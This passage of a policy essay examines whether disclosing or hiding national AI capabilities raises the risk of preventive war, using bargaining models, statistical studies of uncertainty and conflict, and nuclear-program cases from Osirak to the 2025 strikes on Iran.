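*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar problem in a game between an attacker and a defender who may be strong or weak. An attacker that cannot tell which it faces makes a minor attack. The paper adds an AI system that knows the defender's type and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the AI reveals this and the attacker stays away. But the attacker now treats silence as proof of weakness and responds to it with a major attack. A weak defender would be better off if the AI could commit to saying nothing, but such a promise is not credible, because the AI would have an incentive to reveal the defender's type whenever the defender is strong.

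A leader in the AI race might also stay silent because proving that its progress is slow could expose military secrets or show a third country where it is weak. If this harm exceeds 0.27 for a slow leader, it will stay silent, and its rival will learn nothing from silence. The leader may also have no way to prove that it isn't running a faster program somewhere else.

Partial disclosure could in principle lower the risk of war more than either secrecy or full openness. Suppose f is 0.6, and both states agree on a test that always clears a slow leader but also clears a fast one 53 percent of the time. A leader that passes is fast with a probability just under 4/9, so the rival does not attack it. The rival attacks only leaders that fail, all of which are fast, and the overall risk of war falls to 28 percent. However, the rival would have to accept a test it knew to be unreliable, and a slow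 leader would still want to supply better proof so that it could concede less.

### Strength, speed and intentions

A state may disclose how strong it is now, how fast it is progressing, or what it intends to do with its power. These disclosures can have quite different effects on the risk of war.

Proof of present strength helps most with the information problem. When A was unsure whether B was weak or strong, such proof stopped A from making a demand that a strong B would fight over. It can also deter a preventive attack. If the leader proved that its rival's chance of winning today was 0.4 rather than 0.5, attacking would be worth only 0.5 to the rival, which would prefer peace even if it was sure that the leader was progressing fast.

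With AI, though, a state may struggle to prove its strength without also revealing its speed. Suppose the leader demonstrates an unreleased model, and the rival lowers its estimate of its own chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.47. This reduces the value of an attack from 1.5 to 1.2. But if the demonstration also raises f from 0.3 to 0.9, the value of peace falls from 1.63 to 1.09. The rival then attacks, even though it has learned that it is weaker than it thought, because an attack is now worth more than peace.

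Disclosing how fast a state's AI capabilities are improving can lower or raise the risk of war. If progress is slow, the two states have only an information problem. There is a deal both would keep, and the rival misses it only because it fears a shift in power that is not coming, so proof of slow progress removes the obstacle. If progress is fast, proof replaces the rival's doubt with certainty that no deal offered today will last. This solves the information problem but shows the rival that it has a commitment problem.

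The leading state's intentions determine how much it will leave its rival after power shifts. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They see two difficulties. A government's behavior today may be weak evidence of how it would behave with far more power, and its intentions may change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. Evidence about intentions therefore reduces the information problem more reliably than the commitment problem.

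Still, reassurance doesn't have to be complete. Suppose a friendly leader would let its rival keep a tenth of the territory forever, worth 1 next period, while a hostile one would take everything. If the rival is certain that progress is fast, it stays at peace only if it thinks the probability that the leader is friendly is at least 56 percent. If it puts the probability of fast progress, f, at 0.6, about 26 percent is enough. Patell and Guest make the same point about real governments, which may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would want to use it against them. They add that if a rival expects to catch up later, the leader's restraint has to last only until then.

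Evidence of hostile intentions raises the risk of war, as it did for Britain in 1939. If the state leading the AI race reveals its military plans to look strong, it may also reveal what it intends to do after winning.

### Early and late disclosure

Suppose both states know that power will shift suddenly, but not until the period after next. If the rival waits one period, it can still attack, and that option is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 today. The leader therefore has to concede only another 0.15 to prevent an immediate attack. But unless something changes, the rival attacks next period, just before the shift. Once the rival's chance of winning has fallen to 0.1, an attack is worth −2.5 and disclosure can no longer provoke one.

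Early disclosure gives both states time, which they could use to slow the shift in power or protect their nuclear forces. The rival could also use that time to prepare an attack.

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models this kind of timing with one state that has a new weapon and another that is trying to acquire it. The second state has some chance of succeeding in each period, so nobody can predict exactly when it will. The state with the weapon may attack to keep its advantage. Burdette and Demelash consider this motive more likely to cause a war over AGI.

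In this model, an attack makes sense only if the shift in power is larger than the combined costs of war and likely enough to happen. Suppose the first state would win with probability 0.8 now and 0.4 once both have the weapon, and war costs each side 0.1 in every period from then on. With next period's benefits valued at 0.9, as before, the first state attacks only if its rival has more than a one-in-six chance of getting the weapon each period. At a lower chance, the rival can prevent the attack by conceding the whole stake until it gets the weapon.

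Real weapons programs usually become more likely to succeed as they advance. Bas and Coe show that the incentive to attack then grows over time, so a state may put off war until its rival seems close to finishing. A state that can see every step can wait until the last moment to attack, but one that sees very little may never feel an urgent need to attack, and its rival may get lucky and finish early.

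Bas and Coe also argue that it is useless for the advancing state to make claims about its progress that nobody can check, because every state would say its progress was slow. If inspectors can check the claim, a state with slow progress may eventually have to reveal this to prevent an attack, while a state with fast progress should reveal its progress later, if at all. This advice is meant to help the advancing state avoid an attack, and following it does not stop the shift in power.

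The Soviet atomic bomb illustrates the advantage of surprise. In the late 1940s, American intelligence generally expected a Soviet test by 1953 and thought one in 1951 or 1952 was unlikely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. It had delayed the test until it had enough material for more bombs, because it recognized that it would be vulnerable with only one. Bas and Coe suggest that the United States had been postponing a decision about war because it thought it had years left. They concede that their model cannot rule out the simpler explanation that American leaders always thought a preventive war was not worth fighting.

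A state that leads in AI could try the same approach and reveal a breakthrough only after its forces had put it to use. But it would have to keep the breakthrough secret for as long as an attack could still succeed.

The risk of war may be lower early on, when neither state has the new technology. Bas and Coe argue that states that know little about the next technology will usually expect it to have modest effects, as most technologies do. War becomes more likely when they can confidently predict a large effect that favors one side. A state that publishes good evidence of what advanced AI will do in war could therefore alarm its rival years before either has built it.

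### What silence does over time

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that sees a rival's progress toward nuclear weapons imperfectly. The rival's program has an early stage and a late stage, and the watching state occasionally learns which stage the program has reached. Bas and Coe find that the watching state waits until the rival's success seems imminent and then attacks, if war is worth fighting at all. It can attack too late, or attack a program that was not close to success.

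The watching state grows more suspicious the longer it goes without news. Suppose that in each period an early-stage program has a 20 percent chance of reaching the late stage, and a late-stage program has a 10 percent chance of finishing. By the formula in Bas and Coe's appendix, the watching state puts the chance that the program is in its late stage at 18 percent after one period without news, 43 percent after three and 59 percent after five. Proof that the program is still in its early stage brings this estimate back to zero, but it then starts to rise again, so a state that relies on showing slow progress has to do so repeatedly.

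If the late stage is easier than the early one, suspicion that a program has reached the late stage levels off. With a 10 percent chance of reaching the late stage and a 30 percent chance of finishing, suspicion never rises above 26 percent, because a program that had reached the late stage would probably have succeeded by now. This limit assumes that everyone learns of success at once, which may not hold for AI because a laboratory could finish a model and use it in secret.

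Bas and Coe also tested the theory on past nuclear programs. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, they examined 219 cases and found that the likelihood of a preventive attack was about 6 percent when a program seemed less than four years from success, compared with 1.9 percent when success seemed further off. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. The pattern fits the theory, but there were so few attacks that the difference between the two rates is uncertain.

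In this theory, better monitoring may lead a state that sees little progress in a rival's program to relax. That makes war less likely but gives the program a chance to succeed before the next check. An AI transparency agreement could likewise keep the peace and still leave one side surprised by a shift in power.

### When the threat of discovery changes what states build

The discussion so far has assumed that the state's progress does not depend on what its rival can see. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) formalize their argument that a state will not arm if its rival is sure to notice. In their model, the rival receives an imperfect signal of the state's decision and then chooses whether to attack.

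Suppose, with invented numbers, that arming would be worth 3 to a state and cost it 1, while a preventive war would destroy 2. The rival would rather fight than let the state arm, because the shift in power (3) is larger than what war would destroy (2). If the rival would detect arming at least two-thirds of the time, the state's expected gain from arming secretly is at most 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is no more than the cost. The state therefore does not arm, and there is no war. If detection is less likely, Debs and Monteiro find that the state may be tempted to arm secretly and present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

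*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) adds the option of inspections. A country secretly decides whether to build a bomb. If it has not built one, it can prove this by opening its facilities to inspectors, but some governments would lose so much face that they would rather suffer an attack. If the country stays closed, its enemy relies on an intelligence system that is right with a fixed probability, which both sides know.

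In one example from the paper, intelligence is right 80 percent of the time and there is a 90 percent chance that the government would never open. The enemy attacks 73 percent of the time. Even when no bomb exists and intelligence correctly reports this, the enemy attacks a closed country 37.5 percent of the time, because the enemy knows that weak intelligence encourages the country to build.

If intelligence were right 90 percent of the time and nothing else changed, the overall risk of attack would be about 18 percent under the paper's formulas. The country would build much less often, since its enemy would probably notice, and the enemy would no longer attack after a reassuring report. Jelnov and colleagues conclude that a country might benefit from leaking information to its enemy. But better intelligence makes voluntary inspections less attractive, because a country that is unlikely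 to be attacked by mistake has less reason to accept the drawbacks of opening itself to inspection.

Baliga and Sjöström reach the opposite conclusion and defend ambiguity, largely because they assume a different enemy. Theirs is an opportunist that attacks a country it thinks is unarmed, so doubt can protect the weak, whereas the enemy in Jelnov and colleagues' model wants to destroy a bomb, so doubt endangers a country that has none. Before choosing secrecy, a state would need to know whether its rival was more likely to attack it for seeming weak or for seeming strong.

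*Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) models a country whose enemy is unsure of its intentions as well as its weapons. A country without a bomb may refuse inspections to deter an attack, or to provoke one and win support at home and abroad. Even with correct intelligence, the enemy sometimes attacks a country that has no bomb.

In these models, states choose between peace and war, whereas in race models, information changes how much effort competitors put into safety (for example, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager 2024, cited in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, 2026).

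The threat of discovery can prevent an AI-driven power shift only if a government can still decide not to start the program that would cause it. If commercial models are already about to change the military balance, disclosure can't deter the shift, and its effect on the risk of war depends on how much the rival already fears such a shift.

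## Whether uncertainty about relative power predicts war

Whether secrecy about AI is dangerous depends partly on what a rival already believes and what it would do if it learned the truth. Neither can be derived from a model, but past disputes offer some evidence. If private information causes wars, states should fight more often when they know less about each other. Political scientists who have tested this disagree. Some find that uncertainty is associated with more conflict and others with less, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure uncertainty.

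### Measuring what leaders did not know

A proper test of the idea would require knowing how unsure each government was, year by year, about its power relative to its rival's. Governments do not publish this, and leaders seldom write down how likely they think they are to win. Most studies therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that should rise and fall with the uncertainty, such as how evenly matched two states are.

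Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that if states fight because each lacks information about the other, a researcher could predict which disputes would end in war only by being better informed than the leaders were. Leaders who had that information would have used it to reach a deal. The error term in the title is the part of an outcome that a statistical model's variables fail to explain.

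In the earlier example of a rival that may be secretly strong, A judged the odds correctly and still ended up at war 30 percent of the time. A researcher who studied a hundred such disputes would find about thirty wars, but couldn't distinguish them from the other seventy disputes using only what A could see. The researcher could learn only that disputes of this kind are riskier than others.

A link between uncertainty and war can be hard to detect. State A is just as unsure about state B when the chance that B is strong is 30 percent as when it is 70 percent. At 30 percent, A risks an offer that a strong B would reject, so 30 percent of disputes end in war. At 70 percent, A makes an offer that even a strong B would accept, so there is no war. Even a perfect measure of A's uncertainty would not distinguish the two cases.

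### Evenly matched states

In bargaining theory, the balance of power does not by itself make war more or less likely. Reed's *Information, Power, and War* (2003) argues that it matters indirectly, through its effect on private information. In Reed's model, a challenger makes one demand without knowing the least that the defender would accept, and states have the most private information when they are close to equal in power. Reed's statistical analysis finds that militarized conflict is also more likely between such states. This agrees with Blainey's view that near-equals are especially likely to disagree about who would win.

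The weakness is that Reed infers uncertainty from the balance of power. Two states are also close to equal when one is overtaking the other, and the state losing its lead may then fight because it expects worse terms later. The commitment problem can therefore produce the same pattern even if each state knows exactly how strong the other is. If the United States and China went to war just as China was catching up in AI, the war would count as support for both explanations.

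Equality is also hard to measure. Researchers usually use the ratio of two states' scores on an index that combines population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, military personnel and military spending. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) tested how well this ratio predicts which side prevails in a dispute. According to PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, it does no better than random guessing. Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a better predictor from the same data, which suggests that the standard ratio predicts poorly partly because of how it combines the index's components.

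If the ratio poorly predicts who would win, many pairs of states that look equal by that measure may not have been equal, and their leaders may have known it. Data on military spending are also missing for about 14 percent of country-years from 1816 to 2001. Leaders often have reasons to hide what they spend, so the figures may be least accurate in the cases where secrecy mattered most.

In *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, Irajpanah (2023) checked whether professional analysts find evenly matched rivals harder to assess. Irajpanah used software to analyze the language and topics of 188 National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgments of American intelligence agencies. Analysts expressed at least as much uncertainty about evenly matched adversaries as about unequal ones.

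That gives Reed some support, but Irajpanah takes bargaining theory to predict the opposite, that unequal adversaries create more uncertainty. If scholars can derive both predictions from the same family of theories, equal power is an unreliable proxy for uncertainty. The analysts also found evenly matched adversaries more threatening, and fear may have affected how they wrote about what they did not know. And an analysis of American documents cannot show how uncertain the other side was.

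### When nobody knows how a war would end

Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Reed. They consider the usual proxies for uncertainty imprecise and theoretically inappropriate, and propose a measure that can include any number of states. The measure is higher when several powers have similar capabilities, because any of them might join a war and change the result, and lower when one state is so dominant that intervention by others would matter little.

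The measure was tested on militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. One version covered states across the whole international system that were relevant to a possible conflict. Another covered states in the same region, the major powers and any neighbors of the two rivals. The tests accounted for shared borders, alliances, existing rivalries and types of government.

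Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) reports that as uncertainty across the system rises from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the probability of conflict falls from 15.6 to 9.7 percent and the expected number of new conflicts per year falls from around 11 to less than 1. In the regional version, the annual number of new conflicts falls to about a quarter of its original level, but the effect on the likelihood of conflict is not statistically significant in some models.

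The direction of the relationship is fairly consistent across analyses, but its size varies widely. The probability of conflict falls by a little over a third in one analysis, while the number of conflicts falls by more than 90 percent in another. The global distribution of power also changes slowly, so the comparison is probably largely between historical eras, which differ in many other ways.

Bas and Schub's result does not necessarily contradict Blainey's thesis, because they measure how unpredictable a war would be for everyone, whereas Blainey was concerned with disagreement about who would win. If states A and B both think A has a 0.5 chance of winning, they are as unsure as they can be about the outcome, but their estimates of their own chances add up to one and neither is overoptimistic.

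Shared uncertainty about who would win a war can make a deal easier to reach if leaders dislike risk. Suppose each leader values a share x of the territory at √x, so half the territory is worth about 0.71 and all of it is worth 1. If each side is equally likely to win and fighting lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1, war is worth 0.4 to each side, the same as a 0.16 share of the territory. Both sides then prefer any division that gives A between 0.16 and 0.84 to war. If A were certain to win, war would be worth 0.9 to A, and A would refuse any share below 0.81. The range of acceptable deals would shrink from 0.68 to 0.19.

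Military AI could create uncertainty that both governments share or uncertainty on only one side. If neither government knows how its systems would perform in battle, both have a reason for caution, and a disclosure that removed the doubt could make the stronger one bolder. If only one government knows, disclosure could reduce the danger of miscalculation.

### Other states' secrets and promises

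Allies can create private information too. In separate work published in 2016, Bas and Schub linked secret alliances with a higher risk of conflict. This fits the private-information explanation of war, because a state with a secret ally knows it is stronger than its rival thinks. An undisclosed AI capability would put a state in a similar position, although an ally, unlike an AI capability, can choose not to help.

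*Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) used data on disputes from 1920 to 2001. It found that conflict between two rivals became more likely when the government of a state allied with one of them came to depend on a different group of domestic supporters, unless that state was allied with both rivals. The effect was strongest when the allied state was not a democracy.

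The study's explanation is that rivals become less sure whether the ally will keep its promises. But a new coalition may actually be less willing to fight. In that case the balance of power has shifted, and rivals may be attacking because they have correctly noticed the shift. The study also concerns an ally's resolve, so it provides little evidence about hidden military strength.

Evidence on openness itself would be more useful for AI policy. Bearce, Flanagan and Floros (2006) link information-sharing within military alliances to less conflict, but allies have other reasons not to fight one another. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) also studied rivals, and found that states were less likely to become involved in serious disputes when they or their opponents had reconnaissance satellites. But for most of the satellite era, only a few states had them, and these were rich and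 mostly nuclear-armed, so the effect of the satellites is difficult to separate from that of wealth and nuclear deterrence. States also can't use satellites to assess what an AI model can do in the way they use them to count missile silos.

### Hidden strength and hidden costs

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, show that many studies are mistaken to treat uncertainty about a rival's strength and uncertainty about its resolve as the same thing. They looked for results that hold under any negotiating procedure, since no fixed rules determine who makes offers in a real crisis or when a state may walk out.

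Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning a war. Each knows its own cost of war, which lies between 0.05 and 0.2, but not the other's. War is worth at most 0.45 to either state and an equal split is worth 0.5, so both will accept the split without either disclosing its cost.

Now suppose both states know that war costs each of them 0.05, but each has a secret AI program with an even chance of working. If both programs work, or both fail, each state has a 0.5 chance of winning the war. If only one works, its owner has a 0.8 chance. A state whose program works doesn't know whether the other's does, so it puts its own chance of winning at 0.65, the average of 0.5 and 0.8, and values war at 0.6 after subtracting the cost.

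Any negotiation that always ended in peace would have to give such a state at least 0.6. But a state whose program had failed could behave in exactly the same way, so it would have to get at least 0.6 too. The two shares would add up to 1.2, which means that no procedure can guarantee peace. An equal split would satisfy both states only if war cost each of them at least 0.15. (Fey and Ramsay note that an outside country could also settle such a dispute by adding to what the two sides have to divide. Here it would have to contribute 0.2.)

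This distinction affects which past studies are relevant. Some researchers use a leader's time in office as a proxy for uncertainty, reasoning that rivals know less about a new leader. This proxy probably captures uncertainty about resolve better than uncertainty about strength. A secret lead in AI mostly creates uncertainty about strength, which is more dangerous in Fey and Ramsay's analysis. But Fearon expects resolve to matter more between nuclear powers, so the studies of new leaders may be more useful in those cases than they seem.

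### Evidence closer to the decision

A few researchers have tried to measure uncertainty without relying on the balance of power. *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations* (Kaplow and Gartzke, 2021) derives new measures from published estimates of countries' military capabilities and uses them to study why some states are harder to assess than others. Kaplow and Gartzke propose that the difficulty depends on both the state being assessed and its strategic environment. The article does not test whether uncertainty leads to war.

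Researchers could apply a similar method to AI, since several organizations publish estimates of how far China's models are behind America's. But these public estimates might agree even if both governments were badly misinformed about secret military programs, and they might disagree even if spies had already told each government what it wanted to know.

Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, measures the certainty that leaders and their advisers expressed in more than 850 declassified texts from 44 American crises during the Cold War. Schub finds that certainty about an opponent's military makes war less likely when the available information justifies that certainty. But leaders and advisers often claim more precision than they should, and unjustified certainty can make war more likely.

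Such errors are most common when the officials responsible for diplomacy don't help make the estimate, and when leaders have no combat experience. Exchanging AI test results between governments could cause similar errors, because a figure such as a 93-day lag in public models looks precise and could easily make a leader too confident about the military balance. Schub studied only American documents, though, so the evidence covers one side of each crisis, and the United States was unusually powerful. Officials may also have sounded more certain in writing than they were, especially if they wanted to persuade a president.

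### When states choose what to learn

Most of these studies take states' private information as given. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) points out that states often spend resources to acquire it, through secret exercises, weapons tests and proxy conflicts. Russia, for instance, held its 1999 Zapad exercises partly to assess how aggressive its foreign policy should be. If states are more likely to investigate their own strength when conditions otherwise favor peace, private information may be correlated with peace even if it causes wars. This is a selection problem, because the cases with and without private information differ in other ways.

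In the model, A makes B a single offer. B doesn't know its own strength at first, but it can secretly pay to find out before the offer arrives. Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and B's chance of winning is equally likely to be any value from 0.35 to 0.65.

If A is sure that B has not investigated its own strength, A offers 0.4, which is what war is worth to B on average. But that offer leaves B indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is when B has the most to gain from learning its strength. If A is sure that B has investigated, A offers 0.45, because more of the strong opponents it might face would accept the higher offer.

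| What it costs B to learn its strength | How often B learns it | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.03 | 90% | 40% |
| 0.05 | Never | 0% |

When learning its own strength costs B 0.01, B always learns it, A offers 0.45, and B fights if it turns out to be strong enough to do better in a war, which happens a third of the time. When learning costs 0.03, B sometimes doesn't learn its strength. A lowers its offer to about 0.42, and when B does learn its strength, it rejects the offer more often than when learning costs 0.01. When learning costs 0.05, B never learns its strength, accepts an offer of 0.4 and never fights.

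Every war in this example happens because B has secretly learned that it is strong. But a researcher who compared the first two rows would find that states with less private information fought more often, and might conclude that private information prevents war. Comparing either row with the third would lead the researcher to the opposite conclusion.

Private information can also prevent a war. If B's strength is very uncertain compared with the cost of fighting, A may make a low offer in the hope that B has discovered it is weak. B will reject that offer and fight if it hasn't investigated its own strength, whereas investigating might have shown B that it was weak enough to accept.

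Gibilisco and colleagues conclude that existing correlations between private information and war are hard to interpret as evidence for or against bargaining theory. But in their model, greater initial uncertainty never reduces the risk of war if both sides are unsure only about their relative power. It can reduce the risk only if it is large and at least partly concerns what war would cost B, and if learning is moderately expensive. For hidden military strength, then, comparing periods of more and less initial uncertainty should be more reliable than comparing states that did and did not investigate.

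### Separating the two causes of war

Statistics on past conflicts record that two states fought, but not whether they fought because of an information problem or a commitment problem. Alam, in *Uncertainty and International Conflict*, is developing a method that treats these as two hidden processes, either of which could start a conflict, and estimates each from the factors thought to drive it. The processes are hard to separate because some factors belong to both. For example, near-equal power could mean that two states misjudge each other, or that one is about to overtake the other.

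Fewer studies have tested the commitment problem directly. In one of the more relevant studies, Bas and Coe found that preventive attacks were more common when a nuclear program seemed close to success, but this finding rests on very few attacks.

Laboratory experiments can separate the two causes because the experimenter decides what each participant knows and how power will change. They also avoid the selection problem, since participants don't choose which conditions they face. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), Kai Quek found that conflict became more common when people faced a commitment problem. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley had people divide resources repeatedly while their bargaining strength changed. Participants reached wasteful outcomes more often when their dealings were more likely to continue.

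The theory predicts Tingley's result, even though people usually cooperate better when they expect to meet again. A declining state has more reason to fight when it cares more about the future, because it will be weaker then. In the earlier example of a known power shift, an attack was worth 1.5 to the declining state, and the rising state could offer only 1. If a benefit next period were worth 0.8 of the same benefit now, instead of 0.9, the territory would be worth 5 instead of 10. Assuming the attacker's losses also halved, to 1.75, an attack would be worth 0.5 × 5 − 1.75 = 0.75, and the same offer of 1 would keep the peace.

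These experiments are good evidence that people can respond to a commitment problem roughly as the theory predicts, but much weaker evidence about how often governments do. The participants played for small sums, risked no lives by fighting, and did not have to persuade a cabinet or an army. A government worried about a rival's AI would also first have to decide whether a power shift was coming, a difficulty the experimenter mostly removed by telling participants how the game worked.

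### How much of this applies to AI

The evidence moderately supports the claim that private information about strength can lead to war. The best statistical evidence probably comes from secret alliances, and Reed's result is compatible with the claim. The laboratory evidence supports the commitment problem explanation more clearly than the statistical evidence does. But none of these studies can show how much a disclosure about AI would raise or lower the risk of war between the United States and China. Bas and Schub's result is also a good reason not to assume that less uncertainty always means more peace.

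There are too few comparable cases to estimate directly how secrecy about AI affects the risk of war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secrecy doubled the yearly risk of war between two states from 1 to 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 2,300 yearly observations of pairs of states with such secrecy and another 2,300 without it. The United States and China provide one observation a year. Adding other pairs would help only if they resembled two nuclear powers competing over AI, and hardly any do.

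AI capabilities also change too quickly for the usual data. Researchers generally record national capabilities once a year, but the measured lag of open-weight models can change by weeks within a month. Yearly data could miss a lead that appeared and disappeared between two measurements, along with any crisis it caused. Lists of militarized disputes may also leave out the sabotage of a training run, which could be a more likely response to a rival's progress than war.

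There is also no accepted measure of AI's contribution to military power. The standard index counts iron and steel but not chips or AI models, and it predicts the results of disputes badly even when AI plays no part in them. Researchers could add computing power, but they would still have to guess how well each military uses it. If they guessed wrong, they might treat two states as evenly matched when both governments knew that one was far ahead.

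Fifteenth-century artillery may be a better comparison for AI than most modern disputes. Gibilisco and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Tchaouchev on how information about this technology spread. Early uncertainty about how effective cannons were encouraged conflict. Later, their use in battle brought states' beliefs closer together, and conflict declined. This is some of the most relevant evidence that a new technology is most dangerous while states disagree about what it can do.

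AI's effects would be harder to demonstrate than a cannon's. Someone watching a siege could see whether a cannon brought down a wall. If an army that used AI won a battle, its rivals would still have to work out how much the AI had contributed and whether their own systems could have done the same.

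## Whether a rival's progress has provoked preventive attack in the past

Nuclear programs are a more direct test of the commitment problem than wars in general. A country that gets the bomb becomes much harder to defeat or coerce, its enemies usually see this coming years ahead, and historians can often reconstruct what those enemies knew. If a rival's visible progress provokes preventive attack, it should have done so with nuclear programs. It has in a few cases, but outside wars that had already begun, governments have more often considered an attack and decided against it.

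### Who attacks nuclear programs

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions when states attacked nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons between 1941 and the early 2010s. Most took place during wars that had other causes. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. A government already at war loses little by adding a reactor to its target list, so these attacks are weak evidence that nuclear progress starts wars.

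Fuhrmann also describes about ten pairs of states in which one considered attacking the other but never did. The Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but the United States was not interested.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, used data from 1941 to 2000 to look for what these cases had in common. (Kreps is the political scientist who argues for a fast, visible advance to AGI.) They found that states attack or consider attacking when they feel highly threatened by the prospect of a particular country getting the bomb. A history of violent conflict between the two states is a strong predictor. Other researchers later reran the analysis and got the same estimate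 for this predictor, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases. The target's type of government also matters. Every country without nuclear weapons that suffered such an attack was undemocratic, although several democracies also considered building a bomb.

An earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. This seems to conflict with individual cases. According to Fuhrmann's survey, the United States spared Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it expected severe military consequences, and Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta. The effect may not show up in the data because they group attacks that governments carried out with attacks they only considered. If such fears mostly affect the final decision, a test that combines the two could easily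 miss their effect.

These predictors mostly concern who is building the weapon, but the builder's progress also matters. A cross-national analysis described by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to having a nuclear weapon and drops sharply once it has one, though not below the risk for states that never tried to build one. Bas and Coe likewise found that preventive attacks were more common when a weapons program seemed close to success.

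Schub (2017) argues in *Unfair fights* that a state much stronger than its rival may attack over a smaller power shift than an evenly matched state would, because fighting a weak enemy costs less and because leaders who dislike risk are more willing to start a war they are almost sure to win. In the earlier example of a known power shift, suppose the declining state would win today with probability 0.9. If war costs it 3.5, as before, it attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 5 percentage points. If war costs it only 1, a fall of just over 2 points is enough.

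In an early version of the study, Schub examined 113 episodes involving rivals and nuclear programs. The estimated probability of preventive conflict was 16 percent for a pair as evenly matched as Egypt and Iraq, and 21 percentage points higher for a pair as unequal as the United States and Iraq. Schub cautions that power shifts do not occur at random. A weak state that expects an attack may never start a program, and so would not appear in the data.

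Schub considers the result good news for the United States and China, because it implies that near-equals go to war only over large shifts in power. But people worry about AI because it might cause such a shift. The result also fits poorly with the fear that a lagging China would attack a stronger United States. In most peacetime attacks on nuclear programs, a strong state attacked a weaker one.

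### What the attackers knew

*Striking First* (2006), a RAND study led by Karl Mueller, proposes that a first strike becomes more attractive as the enemy threat seems more certain and the advantage of attacking first grows. By this reasoning, a state that reveals its progress could make an attack on itself more likely. But the attackers in the best-known cases differed widely in how much information they had, and they disagreed with other governments more about the target's intentions than about what it had built.

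Israel knew a great deal about Osirak, the Iraqi reactor it bombed in 1981. France had supplied the reactor openly, and it was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Because of this openness, Israel knew where the reactor was and when it would start up, after which bombing it could have spread radiation. The openness did not persuade Israeli leaders that Saddam Hussein wanted the reactor for research. Iraq was not close to having a bomb. After the raid, it put far more people and money into a secret program, parts of which survived the American bombing in 1991 because, as Fuhrmann notes, the United States did not know they existed.

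Syria secretly built a reactor in the desert with North Korean help. Israel identified it in 2007 and shared its evidence with the United States. American agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had not found a plant to extract plutonium. President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb it. He later wrote that the bombing would have been easy but that attacking a sovereign country without warning "would create severe blowback." Israel bombed the reactor that September. The two governments had much the same evidence, so something else must explain their different decisions, most likely how threatened each felt.

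Secrecy had protected the Syrian reactor for years, but it left Syria in a poor position once Israel discovered the reactor. Few foreign leaders condemned Israel's raid, and Syria bulldozed the site rather than let inspectors see what had been there.

In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to stop a nuclear program that did not exist. Iraq had ended its program in 1991, but American agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had restarted it and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade. UN inspectors returned that November. On March 7 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived program, and the invasion began less than two weeks later. Iraq had deceived inspectors in the early 1990s, so American officials could treat the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had hidden the program.

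This case supports the argument that a state should be able to prove its weakness before a crisis begins. But better proof might not have prevented the war, because the Bush administration also wanted to remove Saddam Hussein and might have found other grounds for doing so.

### The strikes on Iran

Iran is the strongest counterexample to the idea that inspections prevent attacks. IAEA inspectors were still visiting its enrichment plants when Israel attacked in June 2025. The agency estimated Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms on June 13, the day the strikes began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs.

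The dispute was over what Iran intended to do with the uranium. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israeli leaders said that Iran was moving toward one and that they could not wait. The United States joined Israel's attack after nine days, despite its own agencies' assessment.

An attack had also become less risky. Israeli strikes in 2024 had damaged Iran's air defenses, and Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah had just lost much of its leadership and arsenal. It is therefore hard to say how much of the decision was due to Iran's nuclear progress and how much to an opportunity that might not last.

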